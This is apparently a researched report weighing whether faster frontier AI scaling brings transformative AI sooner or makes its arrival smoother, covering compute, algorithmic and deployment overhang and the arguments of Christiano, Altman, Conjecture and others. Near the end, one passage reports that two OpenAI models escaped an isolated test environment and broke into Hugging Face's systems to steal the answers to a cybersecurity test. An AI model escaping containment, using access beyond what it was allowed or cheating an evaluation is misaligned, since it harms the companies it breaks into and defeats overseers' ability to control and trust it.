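# Does scaling frontier AI now bring transformative AI sooner, or make its arrival smoother?

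## What the dispute is about

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They keep scaling these models, which means using more data, money and, above all, computing power to build them. Many people who study the risks of AI expect scaling to lead to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They disagree about whether a developer that scales faster today makes the arrival of transformative AI more or less dangerous.

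The shortening argument is that faster scaling mainly brings dangerous capability closer and leaves the world less time to prepare. The smoothing argument is that scaling now leaves less room for sudden progress later, so the last stretch before transformative AI is slower and less surprising. Both effects can be real, since a developer might bring transformative AI forward by a year and also make its arrival more gradual. Whether scaling now is better overall would then depend on the sizes of the two effects.

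### How a frontier model improves

In pretraining, one stage of building a model, developers use an enormous body of text to adjust the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next piece of text. Researchers call the average error of these predictions the pretraining loss. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the link between compute and performance as a power law, which means roughly that each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining error that more compute can remove. How much useful ability each tenfold increase still adds is disputed.

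The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or writing software, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. This stage used to be small and cheap. It has become expensive since late 2024 because developers use it to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Capability also depends on how people use a model after training. An operator can spend more compute on each answer by letting the model think longer or make several attempts. Goemans and colleagues report that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text to reach its answers. Tools also help. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to find a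 previously unknown security flaw.

AI progress depends on three inputs: compute (chips multiplied by the time they run), algorithms (the methods of training and use) and data. These can partly substitute for one another. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. In a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the forecaster Tom Davidson combines compute and algorithms into a single measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. In Davidson's illustration, one operation with the methods of 2025 may be worth ten with the methods of 2020. A company that doubles both its chips and the efficiency of its methods quadruples its effective compute. A company can also raise its effective compute through better methods alone.

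### Timelines and takeoff speed

A timeline is the time from now until AI reaches some stated level. Takeoff speed is how fast AI rises from one stated high level to a much higher one. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that an index scores the AI of 2026 at 0 and transformative AI at 100. Two possible paths from 0 to 100 illustrate the difference.

| Year | Steady curve | Flat, then steep |
|---|---|---|
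| 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| 2030 | 40 | 8 |
| 2034 | 80 | 16 |
| 2035 | 90 | 58 |
| 2036 | 100 | 100 |

Both curves reach 100 in 2036, but the climb from 50 to 100 takes five years on the steady curve and about fourteen months on the steep one. In 2034, with two years left, a government on the steady curve has already lived with AI at 80 and has probably seen some of what goes wrong, while a government on the steep curve has only seen AI at 16.

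The disadvantage of the steady curve is that it passes 50 in 2031, almost four years before the steep one. If the arrival date is fixed, a gentler takeoff means that AI is more powerful in the years before it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in a 2018 essay, writing that slow takeoff means "a larger impact on the world, sooner". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the fast-takeoff view, thought this wording was disingenuous.

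The two also had different periods of AI progress in mind. The older usage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* how long AI will take to get from human level to far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary by Katja Grace, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Christiano moved the dispute to the period before superintelligence. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI*, he expects AI that could drive 50% annual economic growth to arrive some years before AI that could drive 100%.

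People therefore use the same words to mean different things. A gap of a few years is slow for Christiano and moderate for Bostrom. Someone can also expect slow progress up to human-level AI and very fast progress after it, which makes it unclear which camp they belong to. To avoid this confusion, writers have to state which two levels of AI capability they mean each time. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) does this by measuring the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Even if progress is continuous, Davidson puts about a 15% chance on this taking less than a year and about 60% on less than five years. So progress can be very fast without discontinuities (jumps well above the earlier trend).

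A newer proposal measures the pace of physical technology instead of AI's capability level. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) finds both "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work) and "superintelligence" too vague for anyone to say when they will arrive. She supposes instead that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last twenty years, each calendar year after that would bring in those fields.

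On the fast view, AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and technologies that would have taken people centuries arrive in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the same feedback loop also needs robots and factories, so it builds up gradually and is visible in the physical world beforehand, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical of the danger expect no takeoff, and think automation will only speed science up modestly or keep it from stagnating. That would explain why someone can expect AGI in two years and remain calm. Differing definitions may also explain some of the calm, since Cotra thinks the people with the very shortest timelines often mean something milder by AGI, which makes the takeoff they predict look longer.

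An outsider could check Cotra's measure, which is an advantage over arguing about how "super" an intelligence is. But it gives poor early warning, because on her own account of the fast view, physical technology hardly changes while software is improving explosively. Davidson similarly separates capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff, because deployment decisions and bottlenecks affect impact much more than they affect capabilities. The smoothing argument is primarily about capabilities, and whether people notice them in time is a further question.

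### Where "overhang" comes from

The smoothing argument assumes there is unused potential that somebody could quickly turn into capability, and that scaling early would use it up. This potential is usually called overhang, though the term's meaning has changed over time.

Yudkowsky wrote about "hardware overhang" as early as 2008, in the blog post *Hard takeoff*. Processors ran at two billion cycles a second while neurons fired perhaps a hundred times a second, but nobody knew how to use that speed for thinking. Yudkowsky wrote that computing hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that getting the theory right could produce "a huge, discontinuous jolt". Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom stated the idea more plainly in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014). If chips keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence stay elusive, there will be vast amounts of cheap hardware to run the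 software once it works, and copies of the AI could soon outnumber people.

Bostrom's book, published the same year, placed the overhang after human-level AI. A project that had just reached human level might grow by orders of magnitude by buying more machines. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also held that faster hardware progress would bring machine intelligence sooner and leave more overhang when it came, making the intelligence explosion faster. Making chips adds to the overhang, which shrinks only as chips are used for AI.

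One participant in the 2014 reading group objected to Bostrom's fast takeoff by asking why a project would reach human level without already having bought a lot of hardware, if hardware is cheap and helps. This is very nearly the argument that scaling now makes the arrival of transformative AI smoother, because it assumes that developers use up the easy gains on the way.

*Hardware overhang* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, followed Bostrom in defining the term as enough hardware to run many powerful systems by the time the software exists. Five years later, *Cruxes for overhang*, a post on the group's blog, defined an overhang differently, as existing to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially with larger training runs. The concern there is progress towards human-level AI, which is not part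 of the definition, and in particular what happens when a limit on training ends.

*Taboo compute overhang*, a 2023 forum post, reports that researchers were using several definitions of "compute overhang" and asks people to define the term or avoid it. A commenter there suggested separate names for overhang before and after AGI. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tied short timelines to a smaller compute overhang that year, readers disagreed about which definition he meant.

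The distinction matters because scaling can shrink one overhang and leave the other in place. The forum writer devrandom estimates in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) that the hardware needed to train an AGI by current methods could run about a million copies of it at once. A reader of the AI Impacts post argued that this mismatch between training and running compute should grow, because a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. A huge training run therefore uses up spare compute before AGI, but the same machines can run copies of the AGI afterward.

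### Three things that can be in reserve

In the sense that matters most for the smoothing argument, compute overhang is computing power that exists, or that someone could quickly buy or reassign, but that nobody yet uses to make AI more capable. For example, if a developer's largest training run used 20,000 chips and its parent company had 200,000 of the same chips running advertising, the board could make the next run ten times larger with one decision.

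Algorithmic overhang consists of better training methods that researchers have already found, or could easily find, but that frontier models do not yet use. If developers in 2025 had still been using the training methods of 2020, switching to the new ones would have multiplied their effective compute by ten at Davidson's illustrative exchange rate, without any new chips. A limit on hardware does not prevent this kind of jump. Algorithmic overhang is also the hardest kind of overhang to measure, because it includes methods that nobody has found yet.

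Deployment overhang is the gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for, in the economy or in AI research itself. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that among subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user. OpenAI's own employees averaged fifteen times as much. Of the people who used the business version in a given month, 14% had never tried its reasoning feature. The sevenfold difference is a loose proxy for the overhang (OpenAI grants that it is imperfect), because many people have easy questions and OpenAI, which sells this usage, wants more of it. But the overhang surely exists, and people could close part of it without any new model.

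OpenAI calls this gap "capability overhang", a term that also has another meaning. In March 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that GPT-4 had a capability overhang because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what it could do; the programmer Simon Willison recorded the remark. Clark meant abilities that nobody had discovered, whereas OpenAI means known abilities that most people don't use. The overhang Clark described may now be the smaller of the two. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that it has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning brings out what a model can do, at least on the kinds of task it trains on. From here on, this report uses "capability overhang" in OpenAI's sense, as another name for deployment overhang.

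### The question itself

The dispute is about how the arrival of transformative AI would change if the leading developer scaled faster than it otherwise would. The extra scaling could affect both the arrival date and how steeply AI capabilities rise just before it. These effects need to be worked out first on the simple assumption that every other developer carries on as before, and then with rivals, investors, chipmakers and governments responding to the leader's faster scaling.

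Either way there are four possible results.

| Arrival | Last stretch | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| Sooner | Gentler | The leader uses up spare compute early. Every level comes earlier, and less remains for a late jump. |
| Sooner | As steep or steeper | Better models bring in money and speed up research, so the reserve refills as fast as the leader draws on it. |
| No sooner | Gentler | Something else sets the date, such as a method nobody has found yet, and early scaling only fills in the levels below it. |
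| No sooner | As steep or steeper | Rivals would have trained much the same models within months, so the leader's choice changes little. |

The steady and steep curves in the invented example have the same arrival date, so they illustrate "no sooner, gentler", the result everyone would like. People argue most about "sooner, gentler", because it means accepting an earlier arrival in exchange for a smoother one.

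The result can change when others respond to the extra scaling. AI Impacts lists several ways in which AI progress leads to more progress: revenue pays for larger runs, the prospect of further progress attracts investors and researchers, and AI tools speed up the research. Frightening capabilities could also provoke restrictions, but AI Impacts judges that these feedback loops add to progress on balance. As an invented example, suppose that with rivals' behavior fixed, the extra scaling moves arrival from 2036 to 2035 and makes the climb from 50 to 100 take three years instead of fourteen months. The world then has almost two more years in which AI is powerful but not yet transformative, although transformative AI arrives a year sooner. If rivals match the leader's spending, and this moves arrival to 2033 and shortens the climb back to fourteen months, transformative AI comes three years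 sooner and no more smoothly.

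## The case that scaling now makes later progress smoother

Someone who thinks that scaling now makes the arrival of transformative AI safer usually reasons as follows:

1. Compute and easy improvements to AI accumulate whether or not anyone uses them.
2. A developer that uses them early leaves less for a sudden burst of progress later.
3. A slower final stretch before transformative AI is safer than a fast one.
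4. So early scaling has a benefit that offsets some of its cost.

Scaling now also brings dangerous capability sooner. The conclusion is only that smoother later progress offsets part of this downside, and it doesn't follow that developers should scale as fast as they can. Some people accept the argument and still think that speeding up AI is a bad idea.

### How early scaling could use up later progress

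Chipmakers keep making chips and data centres keep installing them, so a developer that stops training for a year can restart with more computing power than it had before. The mathematical model of AI slowdowns in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that installed compute grows whatever a developer does, so a developer that slows down reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it otherwise would. In a similar model, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a developer that has paused then climbs through the later levels faster than it would have without the pause. Both models assume that compute keeps growing, so neither is evidence that it would. That assumption is safe when one company pauses but shakier when the whole industry does, since AI companies buy many of the chips and chipmakers would presumably make fewer without that demand.

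Paul Christiano described in 2023 how using compute early could slow progress later. If AI companies bought every AI chip on the market, they could train bigger models and get a boost the following year. Each later boost would take longer, because the next would require TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, to produce more chips, and the one after that would require it to build new factories. If the companies held back, somebody could still get the quick first boost later, when models were closer to being dangerous.

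The same argument applies to spending. Christiano would much rather the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. If nobody could afford a run of more than $100 billion, to pick a hypothetical ceiling, a developer already spending $10 billion could increase its spending only tenfold, while one spending $1 billion could increase it a hundredfold, perhaps within a year or two.

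Christiano applied the same reasoning to agents, which are programs that let a language model plan, use tools and act over many steps. Companies in 2023 were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they were investing only millions in agents, and agents turned out to matter a lot, a small extra investment could produce a large jump in what AI could do. Christiano compared this situation to "dry tinder". Somebody would make the investment once the commercial incentive was strong enough, and earlier work on agents would make the jump smaller by achieving some of the easy gains beforehand.

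He also imagined that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and more but worse computers. He thinks this would have reduced the risk overall. Further scaling would soon have become prohibitively expensive, and governments would have found it easier to regulate. AI would also have taken up a much larger share of the world's computing hardware, so a later explosion in AI capability might have been several times slower.

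In this argument, takeoff is slower because developers use compute as it becomes available, which shrinks the overhang, and not simply because transformative AI arrives early. If it came early because somebody stumbled on a much better algorithm, most of the world's compute would still be free for it to use. One reader of Sam Altman's version of the argument objected that if transformative AI came within a few years, developers would still have plenty of room to add compute, so the overhang would be large. Another reader replied that Altman was probably making a comparison with a world that stopped working on AGI for ten years and then resumed, by which time chips would have improved so much that a small cluster might be enough to run an AGI.

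### Who has made the argument

Altman wrote in February 2023 that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination of timeline and takeoff speed. He thought short timelines made it easier for developers to coordinate and probably meant a slower takeoff, because the compute overhang would be smaller. A slower takeoff would give researchers time to solve the safety problem by experiment and everyone else time to adapt.

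In the same essay, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. He also expected that slowing down together at critical moments would be important. His plan was therefore to scale quickly at first and slow down later, which only works if developers can slow down when they need to. OpenAI also profits from scaling, so some readers suspected that Altman had found a justification for what the company wanted to do anyway. Its later plans to expand chip production strengthened that suspicion.

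A few months later, the researchers Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz gave the fullest list of supporting reasons. Neither worked at OpenAI or fully accepted the argument, but they wanted to state it in a form that Altman would recognise. They first conceded that a slow takeoff after a long timeline looks strictly better than one after a short timeline, since the world gets just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. The argument therefore depends on a slow takeoff being more *likely* if timelines are short.

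Hadshar and Lintz thought scaling in 2023 might make later progress smoother, partly because coordination seemed easier then than it would be later. The few frontier developers were all Western, and most of them accepted that AI was dangerous. Training took so much compute that it was obvious who was doing it. Later there might be more competitors, as profits grew, barriers to entry fell and employees left to found rival companies. They also argued that the compute overhang was plausibly low in 2023 and could rise suddenly after a breakthrough in chip design, a flood of new investment or a moratorium on large training runs. On this view, the leading developer might do best to use up all the overhang it could find, especially if this brought transformative AI forward only a little.

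The coordination argument is weaker now, because a developer that scales faster today can't count on the small, all-Western field of 2023. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Hadshar and Lintz were right that coordination might get harder, but that means the advantage they saw in moving early was temporary, and developers mostly spent that period competing.

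Some readers of Hadshar and Lintz rejected the argument at a more basic level. One wrote that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company can't simply choose a slow takeoff, although it can bring the arrival date forward. Another reader answered with an invented calculation. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds:

- Takeoff is fast and alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) is hard. Acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%.
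- Overhangs matter a lot and alignment is only tricky. Acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%.

Averaged over both worlds, the chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. Averaging is a sensible way to decide under uncertainty, but nearly all of the difference comes from the jump from 5% to 50% in the second world, for which the reader gave no evidence. Acceleration might instead raise survival only from 45% to 50% in that world. There might also be a third, equally likely world in which takeoff is slow regardless and acceleration lowers survival from 50% to 40% by reducing preparation time. The average would then be 30% with acceleration and 32% without it.

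Christiano makes the weakest claim of the three, and probably the easiest to defend. He had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Critics said that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable and so hastened dangerous capabilities. Christiano replied in early 2023 that he had probably shortened the time to powerful AI by only a few days. He added that slowing AI would lead to faster scaling later, which would "claw back most of the benefits" of the delay. Later that year he guessed that each day gained now through better agents would slow later progress by half a day.

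Christiano was nonetheless unsure whether better agents would help or harm on balance, and said he would strongly discourage anyone from speeding up their development as a way to improve safety. He also thought that accelerating AI in general would have helped in 2012 but had become harmful in expectation by 2023. By then, society was investing much more in understanding AI, and developers were already on course to scale up by another five orders of magnitude "distressingly quickly". On his view, the case for scaling faster gets weaker as developers use up their reserve.

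### Why time near the end may be worth more

Even if scaling early slows the final stretch, the trade is good only if time near the end is worth more than time now. The main reason to think it is worth more is that researchers can study powerful AI only once it exists. Christiano expects the great majority of effective safety work to come when people are working with systems much closer to being dangerous. Such systems might, for instance, exhibit deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. Altman similarly wrote in his essay that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

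Continuous progress also lets researchers use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Hadshar and Lintz gave the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. This is plausible if GPT-6 is somewhat better than GPT-5, but much less so if it is vastly better, because the older model may be unable to evaluate what the newer one is doing.

Extra time shortly before AGI may also help governments make laws. They tend to respond to things that have already happened, and they need months or years to draft and approve new measures. Hadshar and Lintz therefore thought the most useful time for regulation is after very powerful systems are in use but before AGI.

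Hadshar and Lintz acknowledged that a slow takeoff also has a drawback, because it gives more companies and governments time to get powerful models than a sudden jump by one developer would. They thought short timelines would partly offset this by keeping the lead among the companies that already had it. That argument is weaker now that Chinese developers are less than a year behind. I think a slow takeoff still helps safety research, because having the real system to study is hard to replace. The benefit for regulation is less clear, because a government can use the extra months only if it notices what is going on.

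### The argument from surprise

A separate argument for scaling early is that researchers, governments and the public can adjust to AI if they see it getting gradually stronger, whereas they can go on underestimating it while its potential is unused. This argument would hold even if early scaling used up no reserve.

This was the main theme of Altman's 2023 essay. OpenAI planned to release successively more powerful systems so that people could experience their benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes were still fairly low. It hoped to avoid a situation in which the world has only one chance to get things right. Christiano similarly thought that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and change would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

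ChatGPT is probably the best example. Christiano thought its launch in November 2022 had such an impact because the public hadn't noticed how good GPT-3 was, or how much models had improved since. The launch made people notice. But a critic of Christiano's guessed that it also set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that this was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano disputed the figure because he thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. If so, the launch did less harm than the critic thought, but it also gave the public only a few months of extra warning.

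*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI company Conjecture, lists the argument from surprise among those it considers "dangerous". Conjecture describes the argument as advice to extract as many capabilities as possible from existing systems so that nobody is surprised later. Even someone who doesn't share Conjecture's alarm can see that there are easier ways to inform people.

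The easiest option is to publish what existing models can do, which doesn't require training a larger one. Christiano himself argued for this. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about models' abilities and limits were five to ten times the harm from any acceleration it caused. People who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so outsiders learn the most from publication. The developers keenest to scale are also already going nearly as fast as they can, so more excitement adds little to their speed.

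Governments could also do the measuring themselves. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the US government learn to measure frontier capabilities reliably, partly with private tests that companies can't prepare for. It also recommends letting outside evaluators test models that companies use only internally. A good forecast can also help by getting officials' attention. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Writing the scenario didn't require training a frontier model, although existing models may have made it easier to believe.

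But evaluators can test only models that exist. Testing GPT-3 more carefully in 2022 could not have shown how a 2026 model would behave. Scaling therefore provides some information that disclosure can't. This supports the argument from surprise only if the information leaves the company, and often it doesn't. In February 2026, Altman suggested that OpenAI already had models beyond those the public could use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*.

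That summer one such model became public knowledge by accident. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research prototype, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype. Training it presumably used up some compute, which is desirable under the smoothing argument, but outsiders had no warning until something went wrong. The argument from surprise is therefore an argument for releasing or disclosing models, and it supports scaling only when developers go on to do one or the other.

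The timing of releases also matters. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that a company that really believed in gradual change would wait for society to adapt to each model before releasing the next. OpenAI's history shows that holding a model back can be part of a gradual approach. In 2019 it initially released only a smaller version of GPT-2, out of concern that people would use the full model to deceive or abuse others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI later described this as excessive caution from a time when it expected AGI to arrive as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disagreed and said that the staged release was already an example of learning step by step.

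Alexander's objection has become stronger as AI progress has sped up. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If a government needs two years to respond to a model and a better one arrives every few months, breaking progress into small steps doesn't give it enough time.

### From the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 letter

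An open letter from 2023 gives a rough test of whether people respond to AI they can see. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published it in March, days after the release of GPT-4, and called for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful. No leading developer paused, but governments did start to take notice. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

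In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but this was still a big change from 2023, when the pressure came mostly from outside the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the momentum for a slowdown to extraordinary leaps in capability that summer.

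The US government had also begun to react to particular models. As Nolan reports, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. All this is some evidence that people respond more to powerful AI than to arguments about it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already expressed worry in May 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Unlike the 2026 letter, that statement didn't ask for any means of slowing development.

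However, people who watched AI improve gradually were still surprised. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the letter, has worked in AI for a decade and wrote of being surprised "again and again" by how fast it advances. Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, had spent three years evaluating what AI can do and still called the recent pace "a shock". People who chose to sign and comment are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so they aren't a fair sample. But they had closer and more continuous exposure to AI than almost anyone. If that didn't prepare them, a member of the public who tries a new chatbot twice a year is unlikely to be better prepared.

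Visible progress also makes AI more valuable, and so harder to restrain. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to impose any restraint on it. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives were urging governments and rivals to impose limits that no company felt able to adopt alone. *Built for broad benefit* shows the same tension within OpenAI, which wants the world to be able to slow frontier development when needed but also expects that AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

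The biggest problem for the argument from surprise is that the reaction came so late. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun anyone's ability to control it. They also wrote that the world still lacked the tools to slow progress deliberately. It had taken more than three years of increasingly impressive models to produce a willingness to prepare for a slowdown, and by then one might soon be needed.

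Altman once hoped that short timelines would bring a slow takeoff. He now expects AGI soon, but in the February 2026 interview that The Decoder reports, he said that takeoff would be faster than he had originally thought, and that he found this stressful. This doesn't refute the smoothing argument, since takeoff might have been faster still if developers had held back.

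## The case that scaling now mainly brings the danger closer

Most critics of the smoothing argument accept that unused compute could make later progress faster. They object to the price, which is time that researchers and governments need. As a list of premises, their argument is:

1. Making powerful AI safe takes calendar time, since people have to do research, train newcomers, pass laws and set up institutions.
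2. Faster scaling takes some of that time away.
3. The slower finish that should make up for this is only a forecast, and several things have to go right before it comes true.
4. Scaling also leads people to build more chip factories and invest more in AI, and a late burst of progress would run on those chips and that money.
5. So faster scaling probably costs more safety than it gives back.

Scaling is certain to lose time only if a developer that held back would delay the whole field, which is doubtful if rivals would soon do the same work. But if the critics are right about chips and money, scaling could make transformative AI arrive both sooner and more suddenly, with no smoother arrival to offset the lost time.

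### What the lost time is worth

Critics say that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", as Scott Alexander put it in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a response to Altman's 2023 essay. In 2022, forecasters on Metaculus expected superintelligence in about 2043. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, so researchers working on how to control it seemed to have eight years left instead of twenty. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. The forecasts also reflect opinion rather than the measured effect of any company's work. If ChatGPT merely showed people how far AI had already come, part of the twelve-year change corrected an earlier overestimate and was not time that researchers lost.

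Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to behave responsibly once climate change becomes a real threat. Suppose environmentalists expect to have solar power ready by 2045, and the company then invents a fuel that will put every major city under water by 2031. Even if the company keeps its promise, the environmentalists will have lost years they were counting on.

Altman and Christiano would answer that early years are worth much less than late ones, because researchers can't study dangerous AI before it exists. But Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought researchers already had plenty to do. Altman had shown him a draft of the essay, and in comments he later published, Soares wrote that if AI capabilities stopped improving immediately, researchers would have many years of alignment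 work to catch up on, such as finding out what goes on inside existing models. Alignment researchers also told Alexander that existing AI kept them fully occupied, and one said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

Even with a backlog of useful work, early time may be worth less than late time. Christiano guessed that most of the safety community's work in 2023 was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. Still, a field can't do all its work at the end. The researchers who will study the dangerous models have to be trained first, and they will need methods they have already tried on weaker models.

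Soares also doubted that OpenAI's approach would add any time near the end. He expected sharp changes that depended little on how companies released their models, and thought the plan for gradual releases might be a rationalisation for the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. Altman left unchanged the essay's sentence favouring a gradual transition. If Soares is right that the last stretch will be sudden whatever developers do, scaling early leaves less time before transformative AI without making its arrival smoother.

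### Using up an overhang is itself progress

Conjecture attacked the smoothing argument more directly in February 2023, in a response to Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), his defence of work on RLHF. It argued that there is no clear difference between eliminating an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Somebody who gets more out of today's models has made AI more capable, and later developers will build on the result.

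Conjecture's example was chain-of-thought prompting, asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model, knew the trick for a few years before it spread. Once it was public, developers trained models to use it, and the models improved significantly. Conjecture thought the delay had "drastically slowed down progress", and that this was good.

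Christiano disputed this history. He thought the technique became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, around the time of PaLM, a large Google model from 2022. He also thought the delay had almost no effect on timelines, because researchers had often discussed the idea inside the big labs. Conjecture answered that several sources had told it the AI Dungeon story, and that better results also attracted attention and investment. Conjecture was right that the technique was important, since today's reasoning models are based on it. But those models arrived only in late 2024, more than two years after PaLM, so knowing the technique wasn't enough to produce them.

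Conjecture also considered it reckless to extract capabilities as soon as possible, because nobody can tell in advance which ones are safe in which model. It compared each advance to rolling a die that is weighted more towards catastrophe every time. A technique that is harmless in GPT-3 might not be harmless in GPT-4, and the sooner people discover it, the sooner developers will build it into stronger models.

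Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, didn't see why any of this rebutted Christiano, whose point was exactly that new capabilities use up overhang. The same discovery brings AI forward and leaves less to discover later, and each side was describing one of these effects.

Another commenter offered an example of when using up an overhang would clearly be good. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive in ten years, and a magic button would deliver five years of research at once, then halt all research for five years before it resumed as normal. AGI would still arrive in ten years, but the world would have five extra years with the models from the halfway point. At the other extreme, if using up an overhang were all it took to reach AGI, doing so would clearly be bad.

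Real-world scaling differs from the button because nobody stops for five years afterwards. Investors see the better models and spend more, and researchers learn from using them. The commenter therefore thought it prudent to leave an overhang alone unless somebody was almost certain to use it up anyway and doing so early would have no such side effects. Shah found this too strict, since an action can have some bad effects and still be worthwhile. He was right, but the button does show that the smoothing argument depends on later progress slowing down, because early scaling gains time only to the extent that it does.

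### Does a head start grow or shrink?

Conjecture claimed that a small advance today could bring catastrophe significantly closer, because progress compounds. Its graph showed two exponential curves, one starting slightly above the other and reaching lethal AGI much sooner. Shah pointed out that the "small" advance in the graph equaled between a third and a half of the time left before catastrophe.

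He also pointed out that exponential growth doesn't have this effect. Suppose capability *C* grows in proportion to itself, so that d*C*/d*t* = *kC*. A discovery that instantly multiplies *C* by *m* brings every later level forward by ln(*m*)/*k* years. If capability doubles every year, a discovery that doubles it saves one year, whether it comes in 2026 or 2036. The time saved stays at one year even though the difference in capability with and without the discovery keeps growing.

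This is true of other growth curves besides exponentials. If the speed of progress depends only on AI's current capability, jumping ahead by a year brings every later level of capability forward by exactly a year, and progress at each level is as fast as it would have been. So the jump doesn't compound, as Conjecture feared, or make later progress smoother. Either effect would require the speed of progress to depend on something else as well.

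Conjecture argued that early investment compounds. It gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which then grows by 20% a year to about $12 billion after ten years. A later discovery would have had less time to attract money. Shah asked why the discovery should be worth the same now as later. A further problem is that if all other investment in AI also grows by 20% a year, the extra money remains the same fraction of the total, so early excitement compounds only if it makes the whole field grow faster.

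Christiano thought the other influences worked mostly in the opposite direction. Companies need time to make chips, train people and build products, and making AI look more advanced speeds this up only partly. He found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring overall timelines forward by only half a year. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later, which would be an even trade if time later was twice as valuable.

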